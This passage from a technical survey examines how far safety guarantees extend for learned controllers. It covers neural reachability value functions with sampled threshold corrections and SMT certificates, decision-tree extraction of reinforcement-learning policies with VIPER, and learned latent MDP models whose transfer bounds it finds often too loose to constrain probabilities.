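Unlike pairwise calculations, the nine-variable network captured positions from which the pursuer can force the two evaders to collide with each other, even though each could have escaped it alone. For the three-variable chase, which has a horizon of one second, Bansal and Tomlin compared the result with a grid solution and found that the unsafe set was wrong by 0.43% of volume. They did not claim a guarantee, and wrote that a learned function will inevitably contain errors, which makes theoretical guarantees difficult.

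### How a small residual can hide a crash

*ConDR* (2026) notes that neural methods recover the exact value only in the limit where the residual vanishes over the whole domain. The residual reported in training is an average over samples, which can be tiny while the value is badly wrong. If the residual is 10 in a region covering one ten-thousandth of the domain and zero elsewhere, the average is 0.001. But the residual is an error in a rate of change, so it accumulates along a run. A run that crosses the region in 0.05 seconds picks up an error of 0.5, and so does the value of every earlier state whose best run passes through it. A car with a true value of −0.3 could then have a learned value of 0.2.

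A batch of 65,000 random states, the number used in the DeepReach experiments, would contain only six or seven from such a spot. The policy may also perform worse, because an error in the value function's slope can make it steer toward danger.

### Raising the threshold until sampled runs stay safe

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct the learned value without examining the network's weights. If the learned value $\tilde V$ marks a state as safe, the policy that $\tilde V$ induces should be able to keep it safe, and a simulation can test this. Their main example has three cars, each with a position and a heading, which makes nine variables. The cars drive at 0.6 metres per second, can only steer, and must stay more than 0.25 metres apart. The correction works as follows:

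1. Start with a threshold $\delta$ of minus infinity, so that every state counts as safe.
2. Draw $N$ independent random states from those whose learned value exceeds $\delta$.
3. From each of them, simulate the induced policy until time $T$ and record the smallest margin.
4. If any run fails, raise $\delta$ to the highest learned value among the failed starts and return to the second step.
5. If no run fails, stop. The corrected safe set contains the states with $\tilde V > \delta$.

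The procedure usually ended after three or four rounds. An exact $\delta$ would be the highest learned value of any state from which the policy fails, so every state above it would be safe. Sampling only approximates $\delta$. Lin and Bansal used $N = 75{,}683$, then simulated another million runs from the corrected sets.

| Task | Variables | Safe volume lost | Failures in a million new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
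| One car avoids a circle | 3 | 0% | 32 |
| One car reaches a circle | 3 | 10% | not reported |
| Three cars avoid one another | 9 | 26% | 5 |
| Rocket reaches a landing zone | 6 | not reported | 5 |

The correction removed about a quarter of the learned safe set for the three cars, which Lin and Bansal take as a sign that learned values are less accurate in higher dimensions. For the single car avoiding a circle, $\delta$ was slightly negative, at −0.0016, because the learned values were a little too conservative, so the correction enlarged the safe set.

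Using a single threshold for all states can remove safe states unnecessarily. Lin and Bansal tested the correction on a deliberately poor solution, a network trained for only 8,000 of the usual 100,000 epochs. The threshold rose to 0.37 metres, more than the radius of the obstacle. Most of the errors occurred at one heading of the car, but the correction removed safe states at every heading. They then trained a small network to predict where runs would fail, sorted the states into ten groups by its predictions and corrected each group separately. This recovered 35% more safe volume.

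The target in the rocket result is every state with a horizontal position within 20 metres of the centre and a height below 20 metres. The specification does not limit speed or tilt, so a rocket that falls into the zone sideways at full speed counts as having landed.

These experiments also include no disturbance. All three cars cooperate, whereas DeepReach's original nine-variable task had a hostile pursuer. A simulation must use a specific disturbance, and the worst one is generally unknown. An adversary derived from the learned value function would inherit its errors and might miss the winning attack. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

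### What a batch without failures proves

The method belongs to scenario optimisation, which replaces a condition on infinitely many cases with the same condition on random samples. By the same calculation as for failure-free runs in Racetrack, a batch of $N$ independent runs without failures shows that the failing fraction of the set is at most $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\beta$, if

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \beta.$$

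For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.000001$, this takes 13,809 runs. Lin and Bansal chose a stricter $\beta$ of $10^{-16}$, which needs 36,823 runs by this formula, but they used a looser formula that gives 75,683. The extra runs are useful because, when a procedure repeats until a batch passes, each round is another chance to pass by luck. With 75,683 runs, a set with a failing fraction above 0.001 would pass any one round with a probability of about $10^{-33}$ or less.

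The formula doesn't depend on the number of state variables, so the method works in nine dimensions. But it only bounds the fraction of states in the set that are unsafe, and doesn't prove that any particular state is safe. In the million further runs for the three cars, five that started inside the corrected set ended in collisions, which is within the thousand per million that the bound allows but shows that the set contains unsafe starts for this policy.

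Failing states may also lie close together. In a nine-dimensional box, a box 46% as wide in every direction takes up about 0.1% of the volume, since $0.46^9 \approx 0.001$. The guarantee would allow a failing region of that shape. The fraction also depends on the program's sampling distribution, here uniform over the safe set. If real encounters all start in a region that makes up 1% of the set, up to 10% of them could fail.

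Simulation can do better for a single state. Without disturbances, one run from the car's current state shows whether the policy keeps it safe until $T$, provided the model and the numerical simulation are accurate. A controller can run this check before acting. Hsu and colleagues use a supervisory scheme for learned reach-avoid policies that treats the network as an "untrusted oracle". If there are disturbances, the check has to cover a forward reachable set rather than a single run.

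### Keeping a set that contains known failures

The first method has to discard states until a batch contains no failures, so a few stray errors with high learned values can cost a great deal of volume. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, allow $k$ failures among the $N$ runs and weaken the guarantee accordingly:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta.$$

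Setting $k = 0$ gives the earlier formula. The sum is the probability of seeing at most $k$ failures if the failing fraction is exactly $\varepsilon$. The Clopper-Pearson interval is based on the same binomial calculation.

Lin and Bansal also derive the bound from conformal prediction, a popular way to attach error rates to machine-learning predictions. It scores a set of held-out examples and uses their ranking to predict how a new example will score. Here the score is the smallest margin of a simulated run, with the sign reversed. If 731 of 3,684,118 runs fail, a new state drawn from the same set is safe with probability at least

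$$\frac{N-k}{N+1} \approx 0.9998,$$

averaged over possible samples. To get a bound with a stated confidence for the sample actually drawn, one arrives at the binomial formula again. The two names therefore don't stand for independent evidence.

For the three cars, lowering the guaranteed safe share from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the safe volume from 0.56 to 0.81, apparently measured as a fraction of the whole state space. It also made the permitted share of failing starts 26 times as high. Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad a collision is and how often the cars would start in the added region.

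Another method enlarges the safe set without changing the policy. Lin and Bansal simulate the policy from many states and retrain the value network to predict the smallest margin of each run. The training loss weights overly optimistic predictions a thousand times as heavily as overly pessimistic ones. They then check the new safe set on samples as before, requiring at least 99.99% of it to be safe.

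| Task | Safe volume before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket with no-go zones | 0 | 0.19 |

In the last task, no threshold on the original value function gave an acceptable set, even though the same policy was safe when started from almost all states in a region with a volume of 0.19. The learned values didn't rank these states above the ones the policy couldn't handle. A correction can therefore fail because the value function ranks states badly, as well as because the policy is bad.

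### Bounding the error in every state

A guarantee for each state requires a bound on the residual everywhere, including the spots that random samples miss. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, obtain one with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula. They ask it for any state and time where the residual exceeds $\varepsilon_2$, or any state where the network's error at the final time exceeds $\varepsilon_1$. If the solver proves that none exists, the true value $V$ satisfies

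$$|V_\theta(x,t) - V(x,t)| \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2\,(T-t).$$

The bound grows with the remaining time because an error in a rate of change accumulates. If the solver finds a violation, the program trains the network on samples near it and repeats the check.

This also covers the policy that the network induces. If the residual is never below $-\varepsilon_2$, the learned value falls by at most $\varepsilon_2$ per second along the policy's runs, whatever the disturbance does. For the same reason, the learned value in any state exceeds the true margin by at most $\varepsilon_1$ plus $\varepsilon_2$ times the remaining time. Together, these bounds imply that a run starting with a learned value above $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2(T-t)$ never reaches a margin of zero. This assumes that the run stays in the region the solver checked and that the controller adjusts its action continuously.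 A controller that acts only once per period needs a further allowance.

The worked example is very small. It uses a point with a position and a velocity, a horizon of one second, and a network with 16 sine units. The network passed with a total error bound of 0.30 after 23 minutes of solver time. At 0.27 the solver found a counterexample within 22 seconds, but after three minutes of retraining the network passed in 46 minutes. The network then passed at 0.243 in 92 minutes and failed at 0.219, where further training no longer helped.

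An error of 0.243 is large on this scale. The function that defines the starting set is $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 0.5$, so its lowest value is −0.5. Raising its threshold from 0 to 0.243 would widen the starting disc's radius from 0.71 to 0.86 and its area by almost half. (The caption of the paper's plot gives a radius of 0.25 instead, in which case the radius would more than double.)

| Approach | Largest example | Computation | What it establishes |
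|---|---|---|---|
| Grid solver | about 5 variables | exponential in the number of variables | the value, up to numerical error |
| DeepReach alone | 10 variables | 25 hours of training | no guarantee |
| DeepReach with sampled correction | 9 variables | 75,683 simulated runs per round | at least 99.9% of the corrected set is safe, with high confidence, without disturbances |
| CARe | 2 variables | about 3 hours for 16 units | an error bound for every state and time |

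DeepReach's networks have about a hundred times as many units as the one in CARe. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that the solver limits the size of the network, since every added unit makes the formulas more complex. Their method could use a residual bound estimated from samples instead, but they note that this would not be a formal certificate.

### Allowing errors in one direction only

*ConDR* objects that methods of this kind enlarge the unsafe set by the size of the worst violation. Over one second, the spot with a residual of 10 would produce an error bound of at least 10 for every state, including those whose runs never go near it. *ConDR* also points out that learned values that are too high mark unsafe states as safe, while values that are too low only exclude safe states from the safe set.

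*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) builds a guarantee on this asymmetry. Let $s$ be the time remaining. The learned function $W(x,s)$ must never exceed the current margin, and wherever $W \ge 0$ it must satisfy

$$H(x,\nabla W) - \frac{\partial W}{\partial s} \ge 0.$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which $W$ changes along a run of its own policy. When the condition holds, $W$ never falls, so a run that starts with $W \ge 0$ keeps a margin of at least that starting value until the end of the time horizon. This makes $W$ a certificate even if it is far from the true value. A $W$ that is far too low gives a small safe set, but the set is still safe. If $W$ is too high by $b$ at some state, the run from that state must violate the condition by at least $b$ in total, which always leaves violations along the run for a verifier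 to find.

The inequality still has to hold everywhere, but training enforces it only at sampled points. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a procedure that uses gradients to search for violations, retrains the network on them, and periodically attempts a proof with mixed-integer linear programming, as in the interval-MDP method. These steps use neural models of the closed-loop dynamics and the safety function, which are first trained on sampled data. A successful proof therefore applies to the learned dynamics, and extending it to the real system requires a bound on the difference between the two.

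## Verifying a simpler stand-in: decision trees and learned models of the environment

Two obstacles recur in the earlier cases. The network may be too complex to analyse at every step of a run, and the environment may have no written model. In both situations, an engineer can verify a simpler substitute. The engineer can deploy a substitute policy instead of the network, so the proof applies directly. A learned model of the environment can't replace the real environment, so a proof about the model also needs a bound on how far the two differ.

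### Copying a network into a tree

A decision tree compares one state variable with a threshold at each branching point and has an action at each leaf. All the states that lead to the same leaf form a box in which the action is constant, so a verifier needs none of the bounds and relaxations that networks require. Trees are hard to train by reinforcement learning, however. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore train a network first and then copy it into a tree. Their algorithm, VIPER, uses the network's actions and its action values $Q$:

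1. It runs the current tree for several episodes and records the states. (In the first round it runs the network.)
2. It labels each state with the network's action and adds it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. It draws a new sample from these data, choosing each state with a probability proportional to $V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$.
4. It trains a new tree on the sample and returns to the first step.
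5. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the tree that performs best in a separate test.

The states come from the tree's own runs because its mistakes can lead to states the network never visits. The weight in the third step is the difference in value between the best and worst actions. Suppose that near a wall, braking has a value of 90 and accelerating has a value of 10, while on an open road the values are 90 and 88. The weights are 80 and 2, so VIPER samples the state near the wall 40 times as often as the one on the open road.

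An identity justifies weighting by cost. Over $T$ steps, the return that a policy $\pi$ loses relative to the network $\pi^*$ is

$$J_{\pi^*} - J_{\pi} = \sum_{t<T} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[V^*_t(s_t) - Q^*_t(s_t,\pi(s_t))\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected return from the start, $V^*_t$ and $Q^*_t$ are the network's values at step $t$, and the average is over the states $s_t$ that $\pi$ visits. The number of disagreements does not appear in this sum. Bastani and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor. Just before its left end, a turning leads to a reward of $T$, and the right end pays slightly less. The network goes left and takes the turning. A policy that always goes left agrees with the network everywhere except at the turning, and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees at almost every step but loses very little.

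DAGGER, the older imitation algorithm that VIPER builds on, counts every disagreement equally. Its tree needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score on the Atari game Pong, whereas VIPER's needed 769. Bastani and colleagues also prove a bound on how much return is lost, but the bound requires a convex training loss, which trees don't have. This limitation matters little for safety because the verifier checks the finished tree.

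### What the proofs about the trees cover

| Task | Nodes in tree | Return of tree | Return of network | Property proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 | pole stays up for 10 steps, linearised model |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | never loses, after a repair |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | action is stable under small input changes, at 5 states |
| Half Cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | none |

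The first three trees reach the maximum return, and the running robot loses about 4%.

The strongest result is for toy Pong, in which a ball bounces off three walls and the policy moves a paddle along the fourth side. Between bounces everything moves in straight lines, so the game and the tree together reduce to linear inequalities that Z3, an SMT solver, can handle. Bastani and colleagues use Z3 to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same guarantee applies again after each return, so the policy never loses, however long the game lasts, provided that the ball's vertical speed never falls below one unit per step.

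The first attempt failed because Z3 found a start near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and misses the ball, although the tree had a perfect average over 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs, which were to add a branch at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region, or to make the paddle nine units long instead of eight. Each repair led to a proof in under five seconds. The longer paddle changes the game, so that proof applies only to the modified environment. The original network did not fail from the start Z3 found, but it may fail from others that nobody has found.

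The cart-pole proof is much weaker. It covers only ten steps, while the test episodes lasted 200. The tree has one branching point and two leaves, so ten steps produce at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sequences of actions, which Z3 checked in 1.5 seconds. Bastani and colleagues also replaced the equations of motion with a linear approximation. It is accurate near the upright position but does not enclose the true motion, so the proof is sound only for the linear model.

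They also wanted to prove that the cart-pole is stable, meaning that it settles at the upright position and doesn't merely avoid falling. Neither the network nor its tree had this property, despite their perfect returns. The "provably stable" tree in the paper's abstract imitates a classical controller computed from the equations of motion, not a network trained by deep reinforcement learning. Its proof uses a polynomial approximation of the dynamics and covers at least the states in which all four variables are within 0.03 of zero.

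For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues had no equations for the game's dynamics and could check only single decisions. At each of five states, they computed how far the inputs can change before the decision tree picks a different action, which took under three seconds per state. On a neural network trained for the same game, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and returned no answer within an hour for the fifth.

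As with controllers extracted from recurrent networks, the guarantee covers only the extracted tree, so the tree has to be the policy that runs. The resulting loss in performance depends on the task. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that if a tree can't approximate the network well, the extracted policy performs poorly. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best available trade-off between size and performance, so a smaller tree may achieve the same return. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents acting together.

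### Learning the missing model

*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) presents a method for environments that are available only through interaction. The method learns a finite MDP from the runs of a trained policy. The states of this MDP, called latent states, are short bit strings. An encoder $\phi$ maps each real state to a latent state, and a latent policy $\bar\pi$ picks an action, which a second map $\psi$ translates into a real action if necessary. Training fits the latent MDP to the observed transitions and at the same time makes $\bar\pi$ imitate the original policy. A model checker can then analyse the latent MDP under $\bar\pi$ in the same way as the taxi or frozen lake environments.

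The deployed controller consists of $\phi$, $\bar\pi$ and $\psi$, and the encoder is still a neural network. The method avoids analysing it by measuring how well its outputs match the latent model's predictions. Two numbers, the local losses, express the mismatch:

$$L_{\mathcal R}^{\xi_{\bar\pi}} = \mathbb{E}_{s,\bar a \sim \xi_{\bar\pi}} \big|\mathcal R(s,\bar a) - \overline{\mathcal R}(\phi(s),\bar a)\big|,$$

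$$L_{\mathbf P}^{\xi_{\bar\pi}} = \mathbb{E}_{s,\bar a \sim \xi_{\bar\pi}}\, d_{TV}\big(D_{s,\bar a},\, \overline D_{s,\bar a}\big).$$

Letters with a bar belong to the latent model. $\xi_{\bar\pi}$ is the stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time that $\bar\pi$ spends in each real state. $D_{s,\bar a}$ is the distribution of the encoded next real state, and $\overline D_{s,\bar a}$ is the prediction of the latent transition function $\overline{\mathbf P}$. $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

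Let $\varphi$ be a reachability or reach-avoid event, and let $Q^\varphi$ be its discounted probability after a given state and action. Success at step $t$ counts $\gamma^t$. The bound is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,\bar a \sim \xi_{\bar\pi}} \big|Q^{\varphi}_{\bar\pi}(s,\bar a) - \overline Q^{\varphi}_{\bar\pi}(\phi(s),\bar a)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma L_{\mathbf P}^{\xi_{\bar\pi}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The bound comes from running the real system and the latent model side by side, starting from a state drawn from $\xi_{\bar\pi}$. The real system's state has this distribution at every step, so the chance that the two runs separate at any given step is on average at most $L_{\mathbf P}$. A separation at step $t$ changes the discounted probability by at most $\gamma^t$. Summing $\gamma^t L_{\mathbf P}$ from step 1 onward gives the bound.

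For discounted returns, the bound also contains the reward loss:

$$\frac{L_{\mathcal R}^{\xi_{\bar\pi}} + \gamma K_{\overline V} L_{\mathbf P}^{\xi_{\bar\pi}}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad K_{\overline V} = \min\left(\frac{|\overline{\mathcal R}^{\star}_{\bar\pi}|}{1-\gamma},\; \frac{K^{\bar\pi}_{\overline{\mathcal R}}}{1-\gamma K^{\bar\pi}_{\overline{\mathbf P}}}\right).$$

Here $|\overline{\mathcal R}^{\star}_{\bar\pi}|$ is the largest absolute reward in the latent model, and the other two constants limit how much rewards and transitions differ between latent states. These bounds rest on several assumptions:

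- The real MDP is ergodic. Under any memoryless policy, a run ends up in the same single set of states and keeps revisiting all of it, without a fixed rhythm. Tasks that restart after each episode qualify.
- Rewards lie between −1/2 and 1/2.
- The encoder preserves labels, so two real states can share a latent state only if the same listed facts hold in both. The program reserves some of the bits for these facts, which requires a known labelling of real states.
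- The latent model is discrete, the policy is memoryless, and the discount $\gamma$ is below 1.

Neither loss is known exactly, so the program runs $\bar\pi$ in the real environment for $T$ steps and computes

$$\hat L_{\mathbf P} = \frac1T \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[1 - \overline{\mathbf P}(\phi(s_{t+1}) \mid \phi(s_t), \bar a_t)\big],$$

together with the average reward error $\hat L_{\mathcal R}$. If

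$$T \ge \left\lceil \frac{-\log(\delta/4)\,(1+\gamma K_{\overline V})^2}{2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2} \right\rceil,$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ both bounds hold with the estimates in place of the true losses, plus $\varepsilon$ for returns and $\gamma\varepsilon/(1+\gamma K_{\overline V})$ for events. The transfer is therefore a statistical guarantee, even though the model checker's calculation is exact. The sample size comes from Hoeffding's bound, but consecutive steps of one run are not independent, so a careful analyst would take the transitions from separate runs.

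### A better way to train the model

The 2021 method trains a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data. This training can collapse, so that the encoder maps every real state to one or two latent states. Delgrange and colleagues needed special training schedules and a modified store of past experience to prevent this.

The first version also predicted the bits of the next state independently. Suppose a robot moves to the goal half the time and to an unsafe state the other half. With independent bits for "goal" and "unsafe", the best model puts the robot in both at once with probability 1/4 and in neither with probability 1/4.

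In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) predict the bits one after another, so each can depend on the earlier ones. They also replace the training objective with one based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The new objective includes the local losses themselves instead of substitutes for them. Training does not collapse and is up to ten times faster.

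### A correct bound that exceeds 1

The 2023 paper states its main bound for a distance between a real state and its latent counterpart that takes account of both rewards and labels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\xi_{\bar\pi}}\, \tilde d_{\bar\pi}(s,\phi(s)) \le \frac{L_{\mathcal R}^{\xi_{\bar\pi}} + \gamma L_{\mathbf P}^{\xi_{\bar\pi}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a reward loss of 0.001, a transition loss of 0.002 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the right-hand side is $(0.001 + 0.00198)/0.01 = 0.298$, where the largest possible distance is 1. For a reach-avoid event the reward loss drops out, which leaves 0.198. If a model mispredicts one transition in 500, a failure probability of 0.01 verified on the model could therefore guarantee a bound of about 0.21 in the real environment.

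The measured losses are far higher. In their 2023 experiments, Delgrange and colleagues used policies trained with deep Q-learning or soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous actions. The table gives their results at $\gamma = 0.99$, with the event bound added in the last column.

| Environment | State variables | Latent states | $L_{\mathcal R}$ | $L_{\mathbf P}$ | Verified failure value | $99\,L_{\mathbf P}$ |
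|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 512 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.032 | 40 |
| Mountain car | 2 | 1,024 | 0.014 | 0.38 | 0 | 38 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 64 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 13 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 0.027 | 0.54 | 0.035 | 53 |

Every bound in the last column is above 1, so none of them restricts a probability. Even for the lunar lander, the bound falls below 1 only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.88, a horizon of fewer than nine steps. The verified failure values are correct for the latent models, but the theorem does not let us extend them to the real environments.

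The 2021 paper obscures this problem by stating that its reported transition losses, mostly between 1/5 and 3/5, bound the difference between the two models' values. Under its own theorem, the losses must first be multiplied by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

The estimate $\hat L_{\mathbf P}$ can be large even for a perfect model. On the slippery grid, going south from the start has three outcomes with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A latent model with exactly these probabilities has a true loss of 0, but the expected estimate is $1 - (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.34$. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate grows with the randomness of the latent transitions. Grouping continuous states often adds randomness, since the same latent state may cover some positions about to leave a region and others that will stay.

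Sampling error also loosens the bound. In 2021 they estimated the losses to within 0.01 with $\delta = 0.005$, which takes about 33,400 transitions. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 in the transition loss adds 0.99 to the bound, so it would guarantee almost nothing even if the estimated loss were 0. Reducing that 0.99 to 0.01 would take about 330 million transitions.

The failure values are also discounted. If every cart-pole failure came at step 100, a value of 0.032 would mean an actual failure probability of about 0.087.

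Over 30 episodes per measurement, the distilled policies match the original policies' returns and sometimes exceed them. Delgrange and colleagues suggest that giving similar states the same action removes some of the original policy's fragility. They found it laborious to distil policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots. Like other training results, these returns are only averages over test runs.

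### Usual states, rare states and drift

The bound covers the average gap over the states that $\bar\pi$ usually visits, and does not separately bound the gap in any one state, including the initial state. If every episode begins in the same state and lasts 200 steps, that state accounts for 1/200 of the visits, so the gap there could be 200 times the average. An earlier framework, DeepMDP, also defined losses over the entire state space, but Delgrange and colleagues point out that these are often infeasible to measure.

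They do give a version for individual states. For two real states with the same latent state, the difference between their event probabilities is at most

$$\frac{\gamma L_{\mathbf P}^{\xi_{\bar\pi}}}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\xi_{\bar\pi}(s_1)} + \frac{1}{\xi_{\bar\pi}(s_2)}\right).$$

If the policy spends one step in 10,000 in each of them, the average bound grows by a factor of 20,000. Near-failures are usually among the rarest states, so the guarantee is weakest in the states that matter most for safety.

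The estimates also assume that the environment stays the same. Suppose the floor becomes slightly more slippery, and every transition distribution shifts by 0.01 in total variation. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this could change the probability of an event by 0.99. An engineer can detect such a shift without retraining by running the deployed policy and computing $\hat L_{\mathbf P}$ again. But suppose instead that one patch of floor breaks, and every crossing of it now ends in failure. If the robot crosses that patch once in 1,000 steps, the loss rises by only about 0.001. An estimate with a tolerance of 0.01 would miss this, although the robot would have a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 steps if crossings occur independently. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) addresses agents in environments that are not static.

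Changing the policy causes the same problem even when the environment stays the same because, as Marzari and colleagues stress, a policy shapes the distribution of states it encounters. Losses measured before retraining are averaged over the old policy's distribution of states, not the new policy's.

### Combining rooms and updating policies

In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024), an agent moves through a map of rooms and has to reach a distant room while avoiding moving obstacles. The method trains a latent policy for each room and exit, together with a latent model, so it needs no separate distillation. It then builds a small MDP in which the actions are these policies and the probabilities are their estimated success rates. From this MDP, it computes a planner that chooses an exit in every room.

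Deep Q-learning alone never learned to reach the target, even with extra rewards to guide it. The combined controller succeeded with high probability, and its observed success was close to the prediction. The theory bounds the difference by the average losses in the rooms. But the planner determines which door the agent comes through, and so which states it visits in the next room. Delgrange and colleagues therefore estimate the entrance probabilities under a planner that chooses at random. Small errors in the estimates still add up over a long route. Across ten rooms, for example, a success rate of 0.94 per room instead of 0.95 lowers the overall success rate from 0.60 to 0.54.

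*Deep SPI* (2025) addresses policies that keep learning. A learned model of the environment is reliable near the states in its training data, but a large policy update can move the agent away from those states. The method therefore limits each update to a neighbourhood of the current policy and minimises the model's reward and transition losses alongside training the policy. Its theorems guarantee that, within this neighbourhood, performance improves monotonically and converges. On Atari games, its practical PPO-based algorithm matched and often exceeded ordinary PPO.

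"Safe" policy improvement in this sense protects the expected return but does not guarantee that the policy satisfies a temporal specification. Synthesis and shielding could enforce one, but *Deep SPI* leaves the use of its learned models for these purposes to future work.
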